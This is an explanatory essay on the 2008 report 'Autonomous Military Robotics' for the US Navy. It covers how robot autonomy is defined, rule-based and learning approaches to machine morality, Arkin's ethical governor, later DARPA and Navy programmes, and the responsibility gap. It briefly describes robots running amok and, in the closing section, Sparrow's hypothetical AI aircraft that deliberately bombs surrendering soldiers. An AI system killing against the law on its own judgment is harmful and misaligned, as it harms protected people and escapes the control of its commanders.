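# Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design, the 2008 report to the US Office of Naval Research

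## Who wrote the report, for whom, and what it set out to do

*Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design* (2008) is a report of about 110 pages on the dangers and ethics of armed robots that act without human control. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University, San Luis Obispo, wrote it for the US Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the American navy. They dated it 20 December 2008 and released it to the public on 2 February 2009. They described it as a preliminary investigation and hoped to inform policymakers, military personnel, scientists and the wider public.

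By 2007, according to news reports the authors cite, the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and they had disposed of 10,000 roadside bombs. Some military robots carried guns or missiles, and people fired nearly all of these weapons. Lin, Bekey and Abney wanted to work out what could go wrong, and who should think about it, before machines began deciding for themselves when to fire.

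### Authors, sponsor and advisers

Lin and Abney worked in Cal Poly's philosophy department and Bekey in engineering. Bekey had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California and written *Autonomous Robots* (2005), from which the report's definition of autonomy starts. Lin directed Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which studies the risks and social effects of new technologies, including robots, nanotechnology and human enhancement. In the group's press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), Lin said that people were generally surprised to hear how large a part robots already played in the military, and that there had been little discussion of the risks. He commended the Navy's foresight in funding the study.

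The group hired three consultants. Wendell Wallach of Yale and Colin Allen of Indiana University had just published *Moral Machines* (2008), a book on teaching robots right from wrong. The report's account of how one might program a moral robot follows their scheme. The third consultant, Peter Asaro of Rutgers, had argued that robot soldiers would embolden political leaders to wage war.

The preface gives a longer list of people thanked for "helpful discussions". Several came from the armed services, such as John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center and George Lucas of the US Naval Academy. The list includes Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who was designing software for the US Army to keep a robot's use of force within the law. He believed that robots could behave better in war than soldiers do. It also includes two critics, Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield and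 Robert Sparrow of Monash University. They doubted that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian, and objected that robots would make war too free of risk for the side that owns them.

The authors talked to both camps, but the two may not have had equal influence. Arkin supplied the standard by which the report judges robots, and a footnote credits him for discussions of many of the issues in its long list of challenges. Sharkey and Sparrow appear mostly as sources of objections. Lin and colleagues concede that telling fighters from civilians is at least a hard technical problem, but they reject the objection about risk-free war.

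The US Navy's funding of a study of armed robots also invites some suspicion about the result. Sharkey had already warned that defence organisations might use the fact that ethicists were working on the subject to justify pressing ahead, and then do nothing about the risks. Autonomous Military Robotics includes this worry in its list of concerns. It replies that such lip service would be easy to spot, since anyone could check how much money went to ethics research and whether the military ignored the advice. It adds that by then it could be too late for the people harmed, which makes the reply much less reassuring.

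At least two versions of the text exist, both dated 20 December 2008. An archived copy of Lin, Bekey and Abney's *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008) is version 1.0.4, and the copy on Cal Poly's website is version 1.0.9. The authors acknowledge one Navy award in version 1.0.4 and add a second in version 1.0.9; the press release already lists both. In the older version, they call their group the "Ethics & Emerging Technologies Group" and misname their university as "California State Polytechnic University". The introduction, the survey of existing robots and the main conclusions do not differ in substance between the two versions.

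### The aim

The report was a direct response to the US Defense Department's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007–2032*, one of the most comprehensive accounts of military robotics then available. Lin and colleagues found that the word "ethics" never appeared in the roadmap and that only one sentence addressed risk, acknowledging that some people had raised privacy issues. They thought this was short-sighted and compared it to the case of genetically modified food, where in their view the industry waited for the public to react and then faced a backlash that stalled its progress.

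The stated purpose of *Autonomous Military Robotics* is to help guide research in the field responsibly, "not to encumber" it. The report considers a precautionary pause but concludes that most of the problems are not imminent enough to justify one, because ethicists can work in parallel with engineers. The conclusions end by urging attention to the ethical questions before "irrational public fears" or accidents derail research and national security interests.

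The aim of guiding this technology mostly assumes that it will arrive. *Autonomous Military Robotics* lists whether anyone may deploy such machines at all, legally or morally, among the questions that need fuller discussion, but most of its pages cover the conditions under which deployment would be acceptable.

### The armed robots of 2008

The typical armed ground robot was SWORDS, a vehicle of about 150 pounds that could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. SWORDS and its heavier successor, MAARS, could steer toward a target by satellite positioning, but a soldier at a safe distance fired the weapon. In the air, the Predator and the larger Reaper flew on their own to preset coordinates, but an operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release a missile. The clearest exceptions were fixed guns with an automatic mode: the Navy's Phalanx, which shoots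 at missiles approaching a ship, and a South Korean sentry robot.

Lin and colleagues concluded that no robot in service had "full autonomy in a wide context". They judged that the technology for it was close but not quite ready. They saw a particular need for autonomy under water, where radio works badly and a vehicle cannot easily receive instructions.

### What counts as a robot

*Autonomous Military Robotics* defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. A machine "thinks" in this sense if it makes at least some decisions without an outside controller, so that it appears to deliberate, whether or not it really does. The Predator drone qualifies because it makes some of its own navigation decisions. A remote-controlled toy car does not qualify, because a person decides everything it does. A laptop does not qualify either, because it depends on human input and has almost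 no physical effect on the world around it.

The report defines autonomy in a machine as the capacity, once activated, to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation. A machine can therefore be partly autonomous. For example, an aircraft may steer itself but still need a human to fire its weapons. Programmers determine, in some sense, everything a program does, but the report doesn't count their influence as external control, because otherwise no machine could be autonomous. The definition also leaves out free will, personhood and moral responsibility, which philosophers usually associate with autonomy.

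The landmine is a test case for what counts as a robot. A mine senses weight and acts by exploding, but only a pressure switch connects the two. Lin and colleagues therefore deny that it is a robot, since otherwise a tripwire would be one too. A future "smart" mine that told its targets apart could count. The classification matters because mines are generally banned, partly, the report says, because nobody checks whether the person who steps on one is a soldier or a civilian. If a mine were a robot, a critic could say that the law had already condemned one kind of autonomous robot. Excluding mines lets Lin and colleagues argue that a robot with tested software for identifying targets has at least some ability to discriminate, which a mine lacks.

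*Autonomous Military Robotics* is less consistent about whether a mine is autonomous. In its survey of robots, the report allows that mines "may be considered as autonomous". In a footnote to the appendix, it discusses Patrick Hew's measure of autonomy, which is how long a system runs before it must check back with a human. A mine has infinite autonomy on this measure. The report sets the measure aside and calls it incoherent to ascribe autonomy to unthinking objects such as landmines or a toaster.

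Later policy debate has mostly avoided the question of whether a machine thinks. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (A News, 2026) describes autonomous weapons by what they do. Once activated, they can attack on the basis of sensor data and target characteristics that someone has set beforehand. Not all of them use artificial intelligence. A mine nearly fits that description, with weight as the target characteristic, so the distinction that mattered in 2008 matters much less under the newer term.

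### Seven forces, and two deadlines that were goals

Lin and colleagues name seven "market forces" that they think drive both the development of military robots and the need for an ethics to guide it.

The first force is military usefulness. Robots can take over jobs that the Defense Department calls "dull, dirty, and dangerous", such as long reconnaissance missions, sampling after a chemical attack, and bomb disposal. Roadside bombs had caused over 40% of American casualties in Iraq since 2003. Robots also do not tire, and one robot might do the work of many soldiers. The second force is pressure from Congress, which set two deadlines.

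The third is misconduct by human soldiers. A 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office found that fewer than half of soldiers and marines thought non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About 10% said they had mistreated an Iraqi non-combatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour. The report presents this as a compelling reason to develop robots, which feel no anger and take no revenge. The figures show that the human record is poor, but they don't measure how a robot would behave in the same situations.

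The other four forces are mainly reasons for care. Armed robots had already malfunctioned, in one case with fatal results. Civilian computer systems had failed too. In 2003 a single fallen tree set off a chain of computer-initiated blackouts across the eastern United States and Canada, with practically no time for anyone to step in. The authors feared that fast military systems might also start a chain of events that people could not halt. The third force is complexity. Teams write programs of millions of lines that no single member knows in full, and parts of such programs can interact in ways that nobody has tested. Robots that learn make this worse, since a designer who could predict what a robot would learn would have programmed it in from the start. The last force is public perception, which decades of novels and films about dangerous robots have shaped.

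Lin and colleagues mistakenly describe two congressional goals for unmanned vehicles as mandates. They write that by 2010 one third of operational deep-strike aircraft "must be unmanned", and by 2015 one third of ground combat vehicles, citing the National Defense Authorization Act of 2000, formally the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*. The fractions are correct, but the committee behind the provision directed the Defense Department to work "toward goals" for the next 10 and 15 years. It also added $246.3 million to speed up the work.

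The armed forces reached neither goal. In 2010 all of the Air Force's long-range bombers still carried crews, and in 2015 soldiers still drove the Army's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. The goals also concerned removing crews, not human decisions, since an aircraft that a pilot flies remotely from Nevada is unmanned. Autonomous Military Robotics argued that the deadlines encouraged a rush to market and therefore poor design. The statute is weak evidence of that danger, though the danger may well have existed for other reasons, such as the demand for bomb-disposal robots in Iraq.

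### Better than soldiers, by the laws of war

Lin and colleagues follow Arkin in aiming for a robot that performs better than humans on the battlefield, particularly by committing fewer unlawful acts. They do not require it to be perfectly ethical, which may not be possible. Given what the surveys showed about human conduct, they thought doing better than humans was "a low standard to satisfy, though a profoundly important hurdle to clear".

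"Unlawful" here means against the laws of war or the rules of engagement. The laws of war are the international rules on when and how states may fight. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a particular mission. They must not permit anything the laws of war forbid.

Two duties govern the fighting itself. Discrimination, also called distinction, requires a combatant to tell enemy fighters from civilians and never to attack civilians intentionally. An attacker who foresees that a strike on a military base will kill some civilians may still act lawfully, as long as their deaths are neither the purpose of the strike nor the means of achieving it, and the military aim is worth the harm. Proportionality forbids causing harm that is excessive for the military aim. The report gives the example of an army that wants to take a hillside, which may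 use artillery but not a nuclear weapon that destroys everything for miles around.

Autonomous Military Robotics describes proportionality largely as using the least force that will do the job, and its writers find it easy to imagine a robot computing that about as well as a person. A News summarises the duty as avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, which is harder because it requires comparing lives with military gain, and the two have no common unit. There is also a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

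The case for judging robots against human soldiers is fairly strong. If a robot would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, more civilians would die if the military waited for a perfect one. *Autonomous Military Robotics* asks why anyone should hold machines to a standard that soldiers have never met.

The report is inconsistent about how well a robot must behave, and some versions of its standard are weaker than others. The introduction requires the robot to do better than humans. The conclusions require it to act "at least as ethically as human soldiers", and the discussion of testing requires its mistakes to be, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. A robot that only equals the average soldier would meet the last two standards but not the first. The report also gives no rate of unlawful acts per soldier or per mission to compare a robot against, only a survey of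 attitudes and admissions. A count of crimes would also leave out honest mistakes. A machine without anger might commit no atrocities and still shoot more people in error than a frightened nineteen-year-old would. The conclusions acknowledge that even this relatively low standard might be harder to meet than the report first suggested. They describe "daunting challenges" and name distinguishing combatants from non-combatants as the key difficulty.

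### Six groups of challenges

Near the end of the report Lin and colleagues gather the problems into six groups, with 24 entries in all:

- Legal: who is responsible for unlawful harm, what happens when a robot refuses an order, and whether soldiers consent to the risk of working beside robots.
- Just-war: attack decisions without a human looking at the target, lower barriers to starting a war, and laws and rules too imprecise to program.
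- Technical: discriminating among targets, the "first-generation problem" (nobody knows what harmful errors a new robot will make until it has made them), robots running amok, unauthorised overrides by a rogue officer, competing ethical theories, and coordination among several robots.
- Human-robot: the effect on trust within a squad, whether a robot may defend itself, winning over an occupied population, and "comfort" robots as sexual partners for troops.
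- Societal: desperate counter-tactics by weaker enemies, proliferation, a space race, dependence on technology, and the spread of security robots into civilian life.
- Other and future: the military's use of ethicists as cover, rights for robots, and the precautionary principle.

Some of the listed issues were already problems in 2008, while robot rights depended on software that the authors did not think foreseeable. They did not claim that the list was complete. They considered responsibility, risk and discrimination among targets the most urgent issues.

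### The policy that came later

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

States have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations on binding rules in 2021. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument, but did not authorize the group to negotiate a legally binding treaty.

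## Programming a robot to act morally

*Autonomous Military Robotics* begins its discussion of programming with the difficulty of specifying moral behaviour. Engineers work well from exact specifications, but nobody can write one for moral behaviour, and people would disagree about whose morality to put in it. According to the report, the armed forces have a head start because treaties and military codes already regulate what soldiers may do, which gives programmers a written text to work from. The report also sets aside the worry that morality varies from culture to culture, because an American military robot would follow the American military's code regardless.

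According to a footnote, many of the discussions that follow come from the consultants Wallach and Allen. Their scheme distinguishes between how much a robot must decide for itself and where its moral standards come from.

### Operational and functional morality

A robot has operational morality if its designers have anticipated every situation it will meet and programmed the right response to each. The robot makes no moral assessments of its own, and the people who design and deploy it fully control its conduct. A robot with functional morality assesses moral considerations itself. It has to work out which rules apply to its situation and which takes priority when two conflict.

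Lin and colleagues expect that operational morality will no longer be enough as robots become more autonomous, because robots will enter surroundings too complex to foresee and people will use them for jobs they were not designed for. Engineers also cannot predict how very complex software will respond to new inputs.

In one of the report's examples, a robot sees someone holding a knife over a wounded fighter. The person may be a medic about to operate or an enemy about to kill. Lin and colleagues raise the case only as a difficulty for rule-following robots, but it is useful for comparing the approaches because all of them have to deal with it. An operationally moral robot will get it right only if a designer thought of medics. This limitation matters a great deal on a battlefield, though it may not for a robot guarding an empty stretch of border.

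### Rules and calculations

Top-down programming turns an ethical theory into an algorithm. The simplest candidates are duty-based (deontological) theories, which treat morality as a set of rules that hold whatever the consequences. The report's main example is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, and never to treat anyone merely as a means.

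Lin and colleagues object that someone can follow such rules perfectly and still produce terrible results. They also find it plausible that no finite list of rules can guarantee good conduct in a practically unlimited number of situations. Their last objection, which they call apparently conclusive, is that a military robot would have a "slave morality" because it could choose its means but never its goals, so Kant's ethics would apply only to its commander. In the case of the knife, a duty to protect the wounded from murder is sound, but the robot can't apply it until it knows whether it is watching a murder.

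The best-known rules for making robots act morally are the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov's own stories show how the laws fail, and the report discusses several ways. A robot can do harm without knowing it, so a criminal could have one robot place dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it. The clause about inaction would have a robot constantly stepping in to reduce small risks, but without that clause a robot could start an automatic gun and then watch a civilian walk into the line of fire. A robot following the First Law might well seize a medic's knife to prevent a cut, and so let the patient die. Lin and colleagues write that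 it would need to understand a great deal about context, exceptions and human psychology to avoid that mistake. A more basic problem for armed robots is that the First Law forbids the killing that the military wants them for.

Utilitarianism replaces the list of rules with a single calculation. The agent works out the consequences of each available action and picks the one that does the most good for the most people. Lin and colleagues object mainly that this calculation is far too large, even though it looks like something a computer could do. The robot would have to forecast the effects of every option, decide whose welfare counts and how far ahead to look, and finish in time to act. They also raise the familiar objection that the theory could justify executing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot.

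A rough calculation for the knife case shows how much the robot's decision depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose that an attacker's own life does not count, and that the wounded fighter dies if the robot shoots his medic. Shooting a medic then leads to two innocent deaths, and sparing an attacker leads to one. If p is the probability that the person is an attacker, shooting is the better choice when p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above two thirds. If the medic would also have saved ten other patients later that week, the threshold rises to twelve thirteenths, or about 92%. The arithmetic is easy, but the theory does not specify how far ahead to count deaths, and the robot still needs a way to estimate p.

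The objection that a robot can't calculate all the consequences of its actions is weaker than it looks by the report's own standard, because soldiers don't calculate them all either. Lin and colleagues concede that people get by with rough evaluations and that a robot might too, if it only has to decide as well as a person would.

### Learning and evolution

In bottom-up programming, the engineer puts the machine in an environment where it can try things out, and rewards it for behaving well. The machine develops its own habits from this experience. The report traces the idea to engineers' trial and error, biological evolution and the way children learn.

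In the evolutionary version, a computer runs many variants of a program, keeps those that score best, recombines them and repeats the process. This works when the score is easy to define. For morality, the criterion would have to be something like "survival of the most moral", and Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can define "most moral" without circularity and in terms a computer can apply.

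Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that it might be easier to build a program like a child's mind and educate it than to build an adult mind directly. The report considers giving robots a moral education of this kind, based on psychologists' theories of child development, but finds the learning techniques of 2008 too crude. Bottom-up systems also work best with one clear goal, and are less likely to reach a definite choice when there are several goals or when information is incomplete. They also provide no explanation of the machine's choices.

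A robot trained on thousands of simulated battlefields might learn not to fire at anyone wearing a red cross armband. It might then meet a soldier with no armband who is cutting off a comrade's sleeve to reach a wound. Its training doesn't cover this case, and it has no rule to fall back on. Machine learning has improved greatly since 2008, so the complaint about crude techniques is now weaker, but the complaint about the score still applies because someone has to decide which behaviour to reward.

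### The virtuous robot

Lin and colleagues therefore prefer a hybrid approach that combines programmed rules with learning. They argue that people become moral in much the same way. People are born with a few evolved tendencies, which upbringing, instruction and the company of others develop into a character.

Lin and colleagues build their hybrid approach around virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that focuses on an agent's character instead of the rules it should follow. Virtues suit a hybrid because they are habits developed through practice, and a learning program could acquire something like them. A programmer could also check the robot's actions against a list of virtues and use the list to explain them. Virtues also depend on a role, as good eyesight is a virtue in a rifleman. But a hitman may work better without a conscience, so Lin and colleagues add that a true virtue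 must also contribute to human flourishing. They reject a rival proposal to make intelligent machines basically altruistic, because a military robot must be willing to kill some people. They want a robot that is fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable in telling them apart.

Nobody knew how to build a robot with virtues. The report leaves open how a program would represent a virtue, how it would decide which virtue a situation calls for, and whether the robot would need emotions or something equivalent. It says many technological thresholds remain. A good soldier who saw the knife would look again, notice how the person was kneeling, perhaps shout, and wait. This is probably the best response any of the approaches gives. But it requires the same skill in reading people that the First Law robot lacked, and engineers would still have to work out how to produce that skill, even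 if they called it a virtue.

For the foreseeable future, the report advises engineers to give the robot a "virtuous partial character" and make sure that it enters only situations that character can handle.

### The laws of war as a stand-in for morality

Lin and colleagues write that a military robot's moral character will probably consist of the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which the robot must obey steadfastly. These would serve as "a proxy for a full-fledged morality". The proposal is attractive because the rules already exist, commanders can change the rules of engagement from mission to mission, and engineers can proceed before philosophers agree about morality. Law and morality are different, but Lin and colleagues think that in war, what is legal reasonably approximates what is right.

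It is also very close to the approach the report had just rejected. Two pages earlier, the report warns that a robot running on fixed rules may "simply do horrible things, precisely because it is rule-bound" in situations its programmers did not foresee. The laws of war and rules of engagement are also rules, so the report's virtuous soldier is still a rule-follower.

The report's best defence is its advice to keep such robots in narrow settings, where there are fewer surprises. This helps, but it returns to operational morality, which was supposed to become inadequate partly because people use machines in unplanned ways. An enemy who learns how a robot works also has good reason to create situations its designers missed. Another possible defence is that soldiers work from incomplete rules too, but they use their judgment where the rules don't cover a case. Lin and colleagues also say that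 officers know a code of conduct cannot assure proper behaviour unless it is comprehensive. The law admits that it has gaps, but its provision for them is of little use to a programmer. Since 1899 the treaties have included the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience where no written rule applies.

So the stand-in avoids the objection only where the law is clear and the robot can detect that it is still in such a situation. A ship's automatic gun firing at incoming missiles on the open sea comes close to meeting these conditions, but a robot on a street does not.

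The law protects medics and wounded fighters who can no longer fight, but an enemy soldier who is about to kill a prisoner is a lawful target. The law is therefore clear in either version of the knife scene, but the robot has to work out which version it is seeing. Even perfect perception would not make every lawful act right. A robot programmed only to follow the law would never spare an enemy it could lawfully kill, as soldiers sometimes do.

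### Arkin's ethical governor

The "ethical governor" is the part of Arkin's software that checks a proposed attack before the robot can carry it out. It sits between the program that decides what the robot does and the parts that act on the decision, and is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey of the field, says researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of a machine that reasons explicitly about ethics. Arkin's work influenced the report, which cites his 2007 design. The 2009 account of the prototype by Arkin and his co-workers does not cite the report.

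The governor handles a proposed strike like this:

1. The robot's control program identifies a target and proposes to attack it.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The design assumes that the robot's perception software attaches a degree of certainty to each identification. If that falls below a threshold fixed before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it may move to get a better look.
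3. The governor fetches the constraints that are in force. The laws of war sit in a long-term memory that takes special two-key permission to change. The rules of engagement for the mission sit in a short-term memory.
4. It goes through the prohibitions. If a single one applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It goes through the obligations. Unless at least one rule of engagement positively requires an attack, it blocks the attack here too.
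6. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. It compares the expected harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance.
7. If the attack passes every check, the weapon may fire. If not, the governor holds fire and reports which constraint was responsible.

Arkin's group tested the prototype only in simulation, with a virtual drone that carried Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone, and its control program proposed an attack. The governor blocked the strike because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building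 and found one that would spare both but probably kill the people in the taxi.

The simulation showed that the logic works when it receives correct facts, but not that a robot could obtain those facts, since the scenarios identified the enemy for it. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin calls the work very preliminary and lists software that can tell combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". The weapon data and the judgment of proportionality were also hypothetical. The law requires a judgment about how much harm to bystanders an attack can justify, and in the prototype a programmer had made it in advance. Arkin's group ranked targets from 1 to 5 by importance and used a table that allowed no collateral damage for a target of rank 1 and high collateral damage for a target of rank 5.

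The governor improves on the report's stand-in in one respect. It allows an attack only when there is a positive obligation to attack, so a robot does nothing when the rules of engagement don't cover a situation, and overlooking a reason to fire does no damage. But the robot can still attack when there is a reason to hold fire that nobody foresaw, because the governor checks only the prohibitions on its list. It blocked the attack on the mourners because they were near a listed kind of place, and it would have allowed an attack on the same funeral in an open field.

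The governor's decision about the person with the knife depends on the perception software's confidence that the person is a combatant. If that confidence is 70% and the threshold is 90%, the governor blocks the shot. Arkin considers this restraint an advantage over soldiers, because a robot need not shoot first to protect itself. If the confidence is 95% but the person is not a combatant, the governor may still allow the shot, provided a rule of engagement calls for it.

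Later critics have concentrated on these two weak points. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the crucial question is how to ensure that the robot classifies a situation correctly before it applies moral rules, though it grants that war robots might one day be statistically better soldiers. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response is proportional. It argues that hard constraints are still useful because they can guarantee mathematically that a program never enters a forbidden state, and because the program can report which constraint stopped it. That guarantee applies to the program's model of the world, which can be wrong if its sensors are inaccurate.

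There is no public evidence that the US military ever adopted the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that "you just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback". His lab later designed an "ethical adaptor", which changes a robot's behaviour in response to moral emotions such as guilt. This adds a little of the learning that the report called for. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the basic architecture is also used in a system that monitors how a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver treat each other.

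### The Navy's project on moral competence

In 2014 the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for the report, funded a much larger attempt at functional morality. Tucker (2014) reported in Defense One that it would award $7.5 million over five years to researchers at Tufts, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Brown, Yale and Georgetown. Matthias Scheutz, who runs a human-robot interaction laboratory at Tufts, led the work. The shared funder is the only clear link to the report, which Tufts does not mention on its project page.

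According to Brown University (2014), scientists had yet to agree on what constitutes morality in humans, and the psychologist Bertram Malle was to isolate its essential elements before anyone tried to build them into a machine. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) proposes four: a system of norms with the language to discuss them, moral thinking and feeling, moral decision and action, and moral communication. Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* quotes Scheutz's working definition of moral competence, roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act upon and talk about the laws and conventions "on which humans tend to agree". This project therefore also used a stand-in for morality, but a wider one than the laws of war because it included social conventions.

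The planned design had several layers. A fast layer would flag situations that might raise ethical issues. The next would reason about them by combining deduction with analogy, and slower layers above it would analyze them in formal logic. The robot would accept information about ethics in ordinary English and produce arguments to justify its decisions. These arguments would answer one of the report's objections to learning systems, that their decisions come without reasons.

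RAIR Lab, the Rensselaer group in the project, gives a test case similar to the medic's. A robot with a duty to help all injured soldiers finds two but has only one health pack. It cannot obey its rule literally, but it must not freeze and help neither. Lin and colleagues had raised the same difficulty with Asimov's laws, under which conflicting orders can make a robot freeze. The project's publications include a 2018 paper on resolving conflicts between norms when outcomes are uncertain and a 2019 paper titled *Towards the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*. The report had also recommended an approach based on virtue, though this does not show that the paper's approach came from it.

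A 2015 study on the list complicates the plan of adapting a soldier's code for a robot. It found that people apply different moral norms to human and robot agents. Lin and colleagues had expected the two codes to differ in some respects, mainly because a robot has less reason to protect itself. If people also expect different choices from a robot when lives are at stake, the codes may differ more than Lin and colleagues expected.

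### DARPA's attempt to measure ethics

In 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, took a different approach with a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The programme aims to build a test that measures how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to act well in it. It does not build weapons or the software that controls them.

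DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out two 12-month phases. Contractors begin with the Defense Department's five principles for artificial intelligence, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle down into observable behaviour, such as whether the weapon checked a no-strike list, estimated collateral damage or could break off an attack. They then generate synthetic battlefield scenes as a camera, laser sensor or radar would record them, run existing targeting software through the scenes and score its decisions. The scenes become harder over the programme, with civilians close by, changing rules of engagement, or an enemy who deceives the weapon. The scores are modelled on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used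 since the 1970s to describe how mature a technology is.

DARPA set targets for the test's coverage and repeatability. Coverage is the share of situations that the test can score, and the targets are 80% in the first phase and 95% in the second. Repeatability is how often the test returns the correct score when small details of a scene change, and its targets are 68% and then 95%. Contractors must also reduce the test to as few inputs as possible while keeping 90% of its earlier coverage. These figures measure the test rather than the weapons, so a test with 95% coverage might still give every weapon a failing grade.

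Repeatability refers to a "correct" score, which someone has to define. Lin and colleagues found the same problem in evolutionary programming, which lacked a usable measure of "most moral". DARPA deals with it much as the report did, by limiting the work to military doctrine, the laws of war, rules of engagement and ethical standards that someone can list, and by adding an outside group to advise on ethical, legal and social questions.

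The call also separates a weapon's ethical reasoning from its technical ability to recognise objects. Contractors may observe how a weapon identifies its target, among other things, but the stated objective is to learn how weapons reason about complex engagements, not how well their detectors perform. This separation is sensible for finding out why a weapon failed, but the medic could still die because of a faulty detector, even if the weapon had a high ethical score.

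In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contractors for the programme, among them Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales. *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025) reported that the New South Wales team included researchers from Arizona State University. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA's account of the programme's history runs from Asimov's fiction in 1942 to a Defense Department strategy of 2022 and omits the Navy's 2008 report. By May 2026 one DARPA-funded benchmark had appeared, *REBAR* (2026), short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness.

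### Language models and "any lawful use"

Large language models have changed one part of the problem. Robots in 2008 had no general knowledge about medics, knives and wounds, and Lin and colleagues thought someone would have to supply it and keep it up to date. A model trained on vast amounts of text has absorbed a good deal of that knowledge.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses this knowledge to address the weakness of fixed rules. The work concerns civilian robots, and its benchmark, also named ASIMOV, is unrelated to DARPA's programme. A language model writes a rule for a robot, invents a situation in which the rule might go wrong, and amends the rule to cover more cases. The situation also goes into a set of test questions. Given a rule against letting anyone hold a knife over an injured person, a model could easily come up with the case of a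 surgeon. The report found that rules miss cases their programmers failed to foresee, and this procedure searches for those cases. It also combines written rules with learning, much as the report's hybrid does. Because the same model invents the exceptions and repairs the rules, any case it fails to generate will stay uncovered.

Other recent work applies similar methods to weapons. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes an imaginary autonomous weapon that must weigh considerations such as protecting its own forces and proportionality, under given rules of engagement. The authors propose a way to derive the weights automatically and try it on two invented scenarios. As in Arkin's simulation, they assume that the weapon's target recognition system is trustworthy.

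*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests whether language models avoid the worst violations of legal and moral norms in a simulated military crisis. Armed forces might consult such models before using force. A model could advise an officer, propose actions that it cannot carry out, or act on its own authority. The study's method is close to the test that the report proposed for robots, which was based on a robot's conduct rather than the theory inside the machine. None of these studies appears to have taken its approach from the report, but they meet the same difficulties because they start from the same body of law.

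Lin and colleagues offered the law as an interim substitute for morality, until engineers could give a robot something closer to a conscience. In February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the Defense Department rejected the AI company Anthropic's ban on using its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The department wanted companies to allow "any lawful use", which would leave the law as the only limit, and Anthropic's competitor OpenAI agreed to those terms. Human Rights Watch is not a neutral observer, since it campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

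In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Elke Schwarz (2026) argues that people should stop asking what would make instruments of violence legally compliant and instead ask whether current conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future. A robot that obeyed every law of war would meet the report's standard, but its use could still lead to more violence.

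## Who answers for what an autonomous robot does

A robot programmed to obey the laws of war will sometimes break them because of a faulty sensor, a wrong classification or something it has learned. A court can try a soldier who commits a war crime. Robert Sparrow, one of the critics thanked in the report's preface, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a robot breaks the laws of war, there may be nobody a court could fairly try.

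### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft makes no error and acts for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. It seems unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyer of the risk and who cannot predict or control the choices of a machine that learns. The commander did not control those choices either. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

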